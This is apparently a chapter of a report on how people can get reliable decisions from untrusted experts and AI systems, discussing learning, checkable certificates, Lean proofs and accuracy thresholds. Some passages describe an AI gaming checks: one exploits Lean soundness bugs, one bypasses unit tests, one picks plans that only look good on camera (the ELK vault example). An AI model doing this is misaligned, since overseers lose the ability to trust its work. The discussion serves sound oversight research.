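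Other knowledge may be impossible for a particular user, or for anyone, to learn, however good the teaching is. Telling a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye may be an example. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes an AI model, trained on 84,743 such photographs, that identified the person's sex correctly 86.5% of the time, and 78.6% of the time on 252 photographs from a separate eye clinic. Clinicians knew of no distinct features that would let them do the same.

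A newer paper, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, calls these features elusive even when researchers map which parts of the image the AI relies on. But eye doctors have had little reason to look for them, since they can see whether the patient is a man or a woman. So the example shows that people can spend a career looking at such photographs without learning these features, but it doesn't show that they can't learn them.

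Chess provides a more direct test because researchers tried to teach human players what an AI had learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the internal workings of AlphaZero for concepts that shaped its plans. They kept those that another AI could learn from examples and that AlphaZero's games captured better than human games did, then showed them to four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700.

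Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move and then pulled the bishop back. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster had put the bishop on its natural square straight away, and called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing the analysis. This player's score on the puzzles for that concept rose from zero to two out of four.

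The improvements are based on few puzzles. Each player had 12 or 16 in each round, so the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. Together, the four went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group that practiced without AlphaZero's analysis, and the later puzzles may have been easier.

If the gains are real, people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows. But these players were among the best students in the world, the concepts they learned were selected for being teachable, and they still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the new puzzles. Schut and colleagues noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, perhaps because they favored familiar strategies. The players had little time, so the study doesn't show whether their scores would have kept rising or leveled off.

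Bowman raised two doubts about human judges that also apply to a student with unlimited time. Even the simplest argument for the right answer may be too complex for anyone, for instance if it involves an exponential number of cases. Checking 2^60 cases at one per second would take more than 36 billion years. People may also have blind spots, kinds of question on which they keep making the same error no matter how often someone corrects them, so more hours of the same training would not help. Bowman thought researchers had surprisingly little evidence on how common blind spots are.

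### When the untrusted expert is the teacher

A user who learns the field from textbooks written by people with no stake in the decision doesn't need the expert. But if the expert knows things that nobody else does, the expert is the only teacher, and an expert who is paid when the user agrees may teach whatever makes agreement more likely. The lessons could mislead even if every statement in them were true. The surgeon who mentions only that dry-eye symptoms became less common after LASIK could teach a whole course by selecting true facts in this way.

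Having more time gives the user some protection. A student with years to spare can look up the study, find how many patients with healthy eyes developed symptoms, and notice what the course left out. This works less well when the student has no other source to compare with the course.

An expert who wants approval may also not teach at all, because users tend to like finished answers. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI tools let novices perform more like experts while making them less likely to become experts. Learners who work to master a subject risk falling behind peers who use the tools to produce more. If so, hours spent collecting answers from an AI system add little to the user's *h*.

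The most careful discussion of AI systems as teachers is the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan that ends with a thief swapping the diamond for a fake may look as good on camera as a plan that stops the thief.

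The system has to predict the swap to predict the video, so in some sense it knows about the swap. Christiano and colleagues want to train a part of the system, called the reporter, to tell people what the system knows. But people can supply correct training answers only in situations they understand, so a human simulator could also do well in training.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a strategy in which AI assistants teach the people who provide the answers. The assistants would suggest hypotheses, design experiments and explain the results. As people came to understand more of what the vault system has learned, they could give correct answers about more complicated plans. A reporter that simulated people as they were before the lessons would get those cases wrong, and training would correct it.

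The teachers are AI systems too, and may be just as untrustworthy. Christiano and colleagues mention several proposals for dealing with this, including debate. The rough idea is to train the assistants only on tasks that people can break into pieces small enough for a person to judge directly. They list many possible problems with these proposals but assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants teach honestly and as well as they can.

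They still find a counterexample, which they call "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent trains neural networks by making many small adjustments that reduce their errors. It can produce useful knowledge that no one can explain. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Training a more powerful AlphaFold might take far fewer resources than training a system that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

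Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the vault system alone. On that budget, the assistants may be able to teach people only part of what the vault system has learned. The system might learn, for example, that a physical effect in transistors that people don't know about corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. A reporter that simulates even the best-taught person would report that the diamond is safe.

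This counterexample works only if people have limited time and computation for the lessons, so it supports the view that the shortage of time is part of what makes the problem hard. Christiano and colleagues present it as only plausible. They accept that someone might find a good argument that groups of people doing science could learn anything that gradient descent can.

They also worry about a problem that more time might not solve. If people skip the lessons and adopt the best model of the world that gradient descent finds, that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People could use it to predict the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there.

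Christiano and colleagues are fairly hopeful even about this. They compare it to aliens giving us the computer code that runs our universe. Working out the rules by ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but with the code, people might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. These numbers are guesses, and a few years is much longer than most decisions can wait.

### Decisions that lose value by waiting

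Lifting the time limit helps only if the decision is still worth making when the user has finished studying. The person with the glasses can spend five months studying because the glasses keep working in the meantime, so the main burden is the studying itself.

A patient with bowel cancer, however, may not have time to learn the field. *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer* (Ungvari, Fekete and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 studies that mostly measured the time from diagnosis to surgery. A delay of 4 weeks was associated with a 12% higher risk of death, 8 weeks with 24%, and 12 weeks with 39%.

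Delay may not have caused all of that. Frail patients may wait longer for treatment and also die sooner of other causes, and when Ungvari and colleagues counted only deaths from the cancer itself, the increases were smaller and not statistically significant. But a patient deciding whether to have surgery can hardly ignore the possibility that waiting raises the risk of death. On the learning curve in the running example, 12 weeks of full-time study would bring this patient to about 83% accuracy, and reaching the bar would take another 9 weeks.

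## If answers are easy to check, the user can check them

Suppose the expert still earns a fee whenever the user follows the advice, the user has an hour, and the bar is 90%, but the user can now tell within that hour whether a recommendation is right. The expert's reasons for giving an answer then don't matter, because the user can check it and follow it only if it passes.

A subject can be simple because its questions are easy to solve, in which case the user doesn't need an expert. It can also be simple because its answers are easy to check, even if they are hard to find, as in a sudoku. This method only requires that answers be easy to check, so the user doesn't need to be able to do the expert's job.

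### Factors and certificates

Someone who wants to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller numbers can try dividing it by each prime in turn. The first 22 primes, from 2 to 79, all leave a remainder. The 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. If an expert gives them the answer "83 times 97", they need only one multiplication to confirm it.

A good arithmetician might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), and skip the divisions. That shortcut works because the two factors happen to be close together. Checking the answer by multiplying 83 by 97 takes the user the same effort however the expert found the factors.

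The gap grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two 20-digit primes by hand takes 400 single-digit multiplications and a lot of adding, which a patient person might finish in about an hour. Recovering the primes from their product by trial division would take more than 200 million billion divisions. Much faster factoring methods exist, but the user doesn't have to know them.

The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate, which is information an expert supplies with an answer that lets a reader confirm the answer with much less work than finding it. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that is quick to check, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does 8,051 have a factor other than 1 and itself?" belongs to NP. So does "Can these 40 exams fit into five days without any student having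 two at once?", where the certificate is a timetable.

The definition covers only "yes" answers. If no timetable works, the expert may be able to offer only a claim to have ruled them all out. Some "no" answers also have certificates. For example, the answer to whether 8,053 can be split into smaller factors is "no" because it is prime, and mathematicians showed in the 1970s that every prime has a short certificate, though checking one takes more than a single multiplication.

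In the running example, suppose both answers have certificates and the user follows only certified advice. The expert knows the correct answer 97% of the time and can prove it. In the other 3% of cases, the expert has no valid certificate and the user decides alone. The user is right in 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.60 = 98.8% of decisions. The fee no longer does harm, because the expert can't earn it by agreeing with the user's mistaken hunch.

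If only "yes" answers have certificates, the fee matters again. Suppose the user treats a missing certificate as a "no". The user would be right 98.5% of the time if the expert handed over every certificate they could find. But the expert could instead do no work, always say "no", and still collect every fee, and the user would then be right only half the time. The user could fix this by paying only for valid certificates. When neither answer has a short certificate, questioning the expert may still help, as it does in interactive proofs.

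Nobody knows exactly how much harder it is to find an answer than to check one. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm could solve a particular NP problem. The company said this reopens questions about the speed of such tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Faster solving wouldn't hurt the user, since checking would stay as easy and more experts could supply certificates.

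### A proof too long to read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Alpöge published no version for people to read. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, a machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge also admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. A person who read one line of the code every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to finish.

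A computer needs much less time. Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded how long these programs took on machines at MIT. One independent checker checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80. Lean's own kernel is much slower, but a user with a large enough computer could confirm the proof within an hour with either checker.

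On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the theorem statements are identical in both versions and that the short one also passed every check.

The shorter version mainly helps people understand the proof, since the computers had already confirmed the long one. Understanding the proof takes longer than confirming it. Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide with the help of AI systems, but the November 22 draft was 265 pages long and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

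Human referees had a harder time with the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka recounts the case in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof in 1998. After four years, a panel of twelve referees declared itself 99% sure the proof was correct. That is well above the confidence required in the running example, but it didn't end the argument among mathematicians. Hales then began a project, which ran from 2003 to 2014, to have a computer check the proof.

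Those eleven years went into writing a proof that a computer could check. For the Riemann hypothesis, the people making the claim had already done that work with Claude's help. A user who demands a certificate leaves the most laborious part to the expert.

### What the computer can't confirm

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained how to interpret such claims. He wrote that before anyone relies on AI-generated code, they need to check that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a flaw in Lean.

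Flaws in the checker matter because of indifferent experts. Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. An AI system rewarded for getting code past the checker does just as well by exploiting such a bug as by proving the theorem.

To guard against this, the people who checked the Riemann proof ran the checks on an exported copy, where malicious code in the original files could have no effect (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two of the checking programs they used also come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that the programs cannot accept a false proof.

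Software can do all of this. But it can't decide whether the formal statement is the right one. In ordinary notation, the statement that Alpöge and Claude proved is

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, s is a complex number and Re(s) is its real part. A user who knows no number theory can't tell whether this line states the Riemann hypothesis. If it ended with "Re(s) < 1" instead, Lean could still accept a proof, but mathematicians have known that result since 1896.

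A non-expert can trust the statement because people with no stake in the proof had written and examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described adding it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, more than a year before. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that it was the statement Alpöge's code proved. The non-expert still relies on experts, but only for one line instead of 17 million.

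In some other recent results, the code does not match the paper's main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), on the social network Mathstodon, quoted Buzzard's count that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

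OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and the theorems may all be true. But someone who assumed that it did would be wrong about 13% of them, more than the 10% the bar allows.

The written argument can also differ from the one the computer checked. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the proof checked in Lean does not correspond to the written one. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

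If the formal statement is right, any valid Lean proof establishes it, so a user who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch. But the mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical texts is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in general. That result rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but people can still agree on what one line means.

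The physicist Peter Woit found a different kind of mismatch in OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. OpenAI had said it proved that the theory exists, which is part of a million-dollar prize problem. Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof uses a weak notion of existence, an objection that would stand even if every line of the code were correct. The official description of the problem excludes that notion unless the solver establishes further properties.

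The person with the glasses would struggle to write down a statement to check, because "surgery is better for me" depends partly on how much they would mind dry eyes, which Mathlib does not define.

An expert who recommends eye surgery because it saves money can show the arithmetic. Suppose glasses cost $500 a year and the operation costs $4,000. The user can confirm in seconds that ten years of glasses would cost $1,000 more than the operation. But if the user needs glasses again after six years, the operation has saved only $3,000, which is less than it cost. Checking the arithmetic therefore doesn't show that the advice is right, because the advice also depends on how long the user can go without glasses.

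### Checks that miss some errors

Most checks outside mathematics let some wrong answers through. Suppose the expert's answers are right half the time, and the check passes every right answer and catches a share *d* of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the user accepts 50 right ones and 50(1 − d) wrong ones. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

50 / (50 + 50(1 − d)) = 1/(2 − d)

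For this to reach 90%, *d* must be at least 2 − 1/0.9, or about 0.89. If a check catches four out of five wrong answers, one in six of the answers the user accepts is still wrong.

The user also has to decide the cases where the answer fails the check. If the question is yes or no and the check never rejects a correct answer, the user can reverse every answer that fails. The share of correct decisions is then (1 + *d*)/2, which is 90% when *d* is 0.8.

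| Share of wrong answers caught (*d*) | Accepted answers that are right | All decisions right, with failed answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.50 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 0.80 | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| 0.89 | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| 0.99 | 99.0% | 99.5% |

Reversing doesn't work when there are more than two options, because knowing that one treatment is wrong doesn't tell the user which of the others is right.

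The required *d* also depends on how often the expert is right before the check. An expert who recommends what the user favors is right 60% of the time, so *d* only has to be about 0.83 for the accepted answers to be right often enough. If only one answer in ten is right, *d* has to be almost 0.99, because many more wrong answers could pass the check.

A user can combine weak checks. Two checks that each catch 70% of errors will together catch 91% if they miss errors independently, but the second adds nothing if it misses the same errors as the first. Running several kernels on the same proof also relies on one catching errors that another misses.

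All these figures assume that the expert's errors resemble the ones on which the user measured *d*. An expert who is paid when the user accepts an answer has a reason to look for errors that pass the check. Suppose the check catches 95% of bad arguments, and the expert can privately try 50 arguments for the wrong answer. If each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

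If the expert does this whenever the correct answer is inconvenient, which is half the time, only 52% of the answers that the user accepts will be right. The check still catches 95% of bad arguments on average, but the bad arguments that the user sees aren't typical.

The expert doesn't have to plan any of this, because reinforcement learning against a flawed check can find the flaws by itself. In a 2025 essay on using AI systems for alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists this as one way evaluation fails. For example, an AI system might bypass the unit tests meant to show whether its code works.

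Errors that survive checking may also be the worst ones. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* contrasts buggy code, which people can spot and fix, with code that hides a security vulnerability. It also gives the example of engineering calculations that look fine, though the building will collapse in the first storm. Such errors are a problem even if they are rare, and work on harder tasks is often harder to evaluate.

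A user who can check only some of the answers faces a related problem, because the expert may be able to guess which ones.

### Whether checking is usually easier than doing

People who expect to hand difficult research to AI systems often rely on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. In an essay on outsourcing alignment research, johnswentworth argues that the main obstacle is the buyer's ignorance.

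The essay starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. Three lines on a flat sheet of paper can't all be perpendicular to one another. The client doesn't know enough to see this, so they couldn't judge a finished drawing either. An expert who wants the fee can deliver something that looks right and hide the problems.

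The client in this situation usually doesn't notice the failure, so they can't learn from it and try again. Hiring a better expert doesn't solve the problem, because recognizing one takes some expertise. johnswentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who blamed ugly American cars on executives whose bad taste kept them from recognizing good designers. johnswentworth advises clients to learn more of the field themselves, and expects even partial knowledge to help.

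A reply to johnswentworth defends the idea that validation is easier than generation. It grants that an arbitrary amateur may get nothing from an arbitrary expert. But people can understand many ideas they could never have invented. If they couldn't, the reply argues, marketplaces of ideas wouldn't work at all, and someone who had solved the alignment problem would be no more persuasive than someone with a wrong solution.

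Another option discussed in the reply is to train an AI system to explain its answers as usefully as possible. According to the reply, this has a difficulty too, because trainers could test the explanations in fields they understand but not in alignment research, where they are the amateurs.

The argument from marketplaces of ideas is good, but it concerns large groups of people who can take years. The Kepler referees were specialists and had four years, but they still couldn't certify the proof. Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding it and yet too hard for the user. If an answer takes 10,000 hours to find and 100 hours to check, a user with one hour can't check it.

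An example from Carlsmith supports the same conclusion. A large group of people who do small online tasks for pay might not be able to evaluate new research in string theory, even if the job were split into many parts or they heard AI systems debate the research.

The other objection to the essay was that people delegate intellectual work all the time. Part of johnswentworth's answer was that some of them are buying something standardized. Such work fits the complexity condition better than it first appears, because standardization makes checking easier. Someone who buys glasses can check them by reading the letters on the wall, without knowing any optics. Earlier buyers have also tried the same product, so many of its faults are already known. Laser surgery is fairly standardized too, and the user can learn from studies of past patients how often the operation causes symptoms, but not whether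 the trade is worth making.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" domains have a clear numerical measure of success, such as how accurately a language model predicts text. In "normal science," which includes most of physics and biology, people have to ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed. But they can run further experiments and check the mathematics, and they have a good record of reaching agreement.

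Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, can't be checked with experiments or formal proofs. People judge it by thinking and arguing about it, and often still disagree. Carlsmith thinks this makes human judgment a weak check, and worries most about the conceptual parts of alignment research, such as strategies for dealing with systems nobody has built yet.

These categories describe what a field can check, which is more than a single user can check in an hour. A user can't run a clinical trial in that time, for example. The eye-surgery question also falls into more than one category. How often the operation causes dry eyes is normal science, while how much convenience is worth a given risk is closer to philosophy, though the user may know more about that than any expert.

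When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they can look at how it came about. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still find out who wrote it and whether other physicists use it. Carlsmith points out that reviewers often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. A user who relies on this kind of evidence still has to judge whether the expert is truthful.

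Easy checking also affects how good AI experts become. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarizes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument that AI systems have gained more in programming and mathematics than in areas like writing or consulting because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each answer. This suggests that two of the four conditions tend to occur together. Training can reward correct answers when a program can verify them, but otherwise it has to reward whatever a person approves of, which is how an expert becomes indifferent to the truth.

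In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI systems' performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. As part of their evidence, they had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

These were early results, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve. The reviewers' verdict also shows that open-ended work isn't always hard to check for people who know the field, though a non-expert with the same papers and an hour to read them would have had to rely on the reviewers.

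## If a lower accuracy is enough, the user can decide alone

In the running example, the user alone is already 60% accurate. If the required accuracy dropped from 90% to 60% and the other three conditions stayed the same, the user could pick whichever answer seems better and save both the hour and the fee.

People make most small decisions this way. Someone choosing between two brands of contact lens solution could ask an optometrist, but a poor choice matters so little that few people bother.

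Asking, learning and checking can all bring the user to 90% accuracy or more. Deciding alone wastes what the expert knows, including the right answer for nearly every decision the user gets wrong.

Deciding alone is enough for a user who only has a decision to make and can accept being right 60% of the time. But Ought asked how to make untrusted experts as helpful as experts who want to help. Deciding alone doesn't make the experts any more helpful, since it would work equally well without them.

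### Setting the bar from the stakes

The 90% bar in the running example is arbitrary, but a user can work out a bar from what a mistake costs. If a wrong decision costs *L*, then raising accuracy from *s* to *a* is worth

L × (a − s)

Suppose a wrong decision costs $1,000. The user loses an average of $400 per decision at 60% accuracy and $100 at 90%. Raising accuracy from 60% to 90% is therefore worth $300 per decision, which is the most the user should spend on fees and time combined. A user who values an hour at $30 and spends the whole hour has $270 left for the fee.

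Learning the field for this one decision isn't worthwhile, because 830 hours of study would gain the user only $300, or 36 cents an hour. On the learning curve from earlier, the first hour adds 0.074 percentage points of accuracy, which is worth 74 cents when $1,000 is at stake. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, starting to study is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $40,500. Each further hour adds less accuracy than the one before, so continuing to 90% is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $214,000. A user with less at stake should stop earlier and accept a lower accuracy.

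This assumes that all mistakes cost the same, which is unlikely for eye surgery. Suppose an unnecessary operation costs $5,000, while needlessly keeping the glasses costs $500 because the person can still have the operation later. Both answers are still equally likely to be right.

| Method | Decisions right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 60% | $1,100 |
| Use a method that meets the bar | 90% | $275 |
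| Always keep the glasses | 50% | $250 |

The share of correct decisions is a poor target when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Always keeping the glasses is the least accurate of the three strategies, but its mistakes do the least harm overall. Given how harmful each kind of mistake is here, the operation makes sense only for someone who is at least 91% sure it is the right choice.

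### Decisions that depend on one another

Some decisions are useless unless others are right too. If a plan has ten steps and one wrong step ruins it, a user who wants a 90% chance of success needs about 99% accuracy on each step, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.9.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |
| 99% | 90% |

Deciding alone is hopeless here, and asking a truthful expert isn't enough either. An expert who is right 97% of the time has at least a 90% chance of getting three linked decisions all right, but not four. To have the same chance on a plan with a hundred steps, the expert would need to be about 99.9% accurate on each step.

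These figures apply when the mistakes are independent. If a single misconception would make either all ten steps wrong or none of them, 90% accuracy on each step gives a 90% chance that the whole plan is correct. The user also needs less accuracy on each step if they can notice and fix a wrong step in time.

When one success is enough, a user who can make several attempts can accept a lower accuracy. If each of three independent attempts has a 60% chance of working, there is a 94% chance that at least one works. A person can choose contact lenses this way, by trying several pairs and feeling which is comfortable, but can't choose an operation by trying three.

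### When no tolerable bar is low enough

Solo accuracy varies widely from task to task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The table shows some of their results, where the human answer to each question is the majority answer of up to three people.

| Questions | People alone | GPT-5-mini |
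|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda (detecting deception) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 12.5% | 19.3% |

A user who settled for their solo accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam would be accepting seven wrong answers out of eight. Deciding alone works especially badly on questions with many possible answers, because a guess among *N* equally plausible answers is right only one time in *N*. Solo accuracy is practically zero when the user has to name the two prime factors of a 40-digit number, or a molecule that cures a new disease.

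A user can get 50% of yes-or-no questions right by tossing a coin, without knowing anything about the subject. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students in their first experiment got 49% right, no better than chance. In an earlier trial of the questions, accuracy ranged from 88% on one about a lottery to 19% on one about a canoe. People would be right more often on the canoe question if they reversed their answers, but they have no way of knowing which questions are like this.

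Several non-experts could vote instead. If each is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of about 41 of them would be right 90% of the time. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so voting helps them less. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five was right 80.6% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. When people are usually wrong about a question, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

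A user who decides alone with high accuracy may still be unable to tolerate the remaining errors. If one decision in a thousand goes wrong and costs $10 million, the average loss is $10,000 per decision. The user also can't learn from ordinary experience how often such disasters happen. After a hundred decisions without a disaster, the user can conclude with 95% confidence only that the disaster rate is below about 3%.

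The same doubt can remain with much larger samples. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without AI advice. These officers treat patients after a three-year diploma. Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the group with AI advice and 2.0% of 4,654 in the group without it. Adjusting for the clinic and the officer gave an estimate that favored the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

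Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went into hospital. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events this rare, so it can't show whether officers who decide alone make more of the mistakes that matter most.

### Leaving some questions unanswered

A user who can't accept 40 mistakes may be able to keep accuracy high by making fewer decisions. Suppose 20 of a hundred decisions are easy for the user, who gets 19 of them right. On the other 80, the user gets 41 right, not much better than guessing. Overall accuracy is still 60%, but if the user makes only the easy decisions, 95% are correct, with one mistake instead of 40. The other 80 decisions remain open.

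Bowman describes this as favoring precision over recall. Precision is the share of answers given that are right, and recall is the share of all questions answered correctly. In the debates Bowman described, a judge who hasn't heard a fully satisfactory case is supposed to stay at 50–50, even if one side argued much better. After months of practice, judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions.

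If a right answer earns *g*, a wrong one costs *l* and abstaining costs nothing, the user should answer only when the probability of being right is above

l / (g + l)

This threshold is 90% when a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. The calculation changes when abstaining also does harm. For the bowel cancer patient, for example, waiting may raise the risk of death.

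Abstaining also requires the user to know which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Jones and colleagues picked out the two right answers and the two wrong answers that each student was surest of. These four answers had an average confidence of 91 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the wrong ones must have averaged at least 82. A student who acted only when very sure would still have acted on some wrong answers.

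Advice can make people much less willing to abstain. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated movie, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first study, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%.

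Later studies paid people 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, and paid nothing for abstaining. With these payments, people should answer only if they are more likely to be right than wrong. These are the results of the study that reminded people of the payments at every question.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| With AI available | 8% | 16% | 76% |

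People without AI roughly broke even, while those who could consult it lost about 6 cents per question. Because Marcoccia and colleagues selected questions that would mislead the AI, the results don't show how often AI advice is harmful in ordinary use. But they show that people can stop abstaining when abstaining would protect them. In another study, people saw the advice without requesting it, and the share of questions they declined fell just as much.

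Confidence rose as accuracy fell. When no money was at stake, average confidence was about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. A user who plans to abstain when unsure might do better to decide whether they know enough before looking at any advice.

### When advice beats deciding alone

Advice is useful only if it makes the user more accurate than they would be alone, which is why some debate experiments record what judges believe before hearing any arguments. The user should ignore advice that doesn't improve their accuracy, and economists' models of advice include an equilibrium in which listeners ignore what they are told.

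Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured the gain and the loss separately. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and secretly varied whether an AI assistant was right. In their first study, accuracy was 25 percentage points above the solo baseline when the assistant was right and 15 points below it when the assistant was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for any mix of right and wrong answers, access to the assistant would raise average accuracy whenever the assistant was right more than 15/40, or 37.5%, of the time.

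A good AI system can easily meet that condition. But with the same effects, even an assistant that was always right would raise the user's accuracy in the running example from 60% to only 85%, which is below the required level.

People may not benefit from an AI even when it can answer correctly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had to use one of three AI models. The others chose their own method, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

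Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, less often than people without them. Both groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined, the person's first message left out information the model needed. People also failed to pick out the right suggestions when they received them.

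Medical students did much better with AI help in a smaller trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. Among 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew which symptoms to mention and could recognize a plausible diagnosis, so they were closer to being able to check an answer than Bean's participants.

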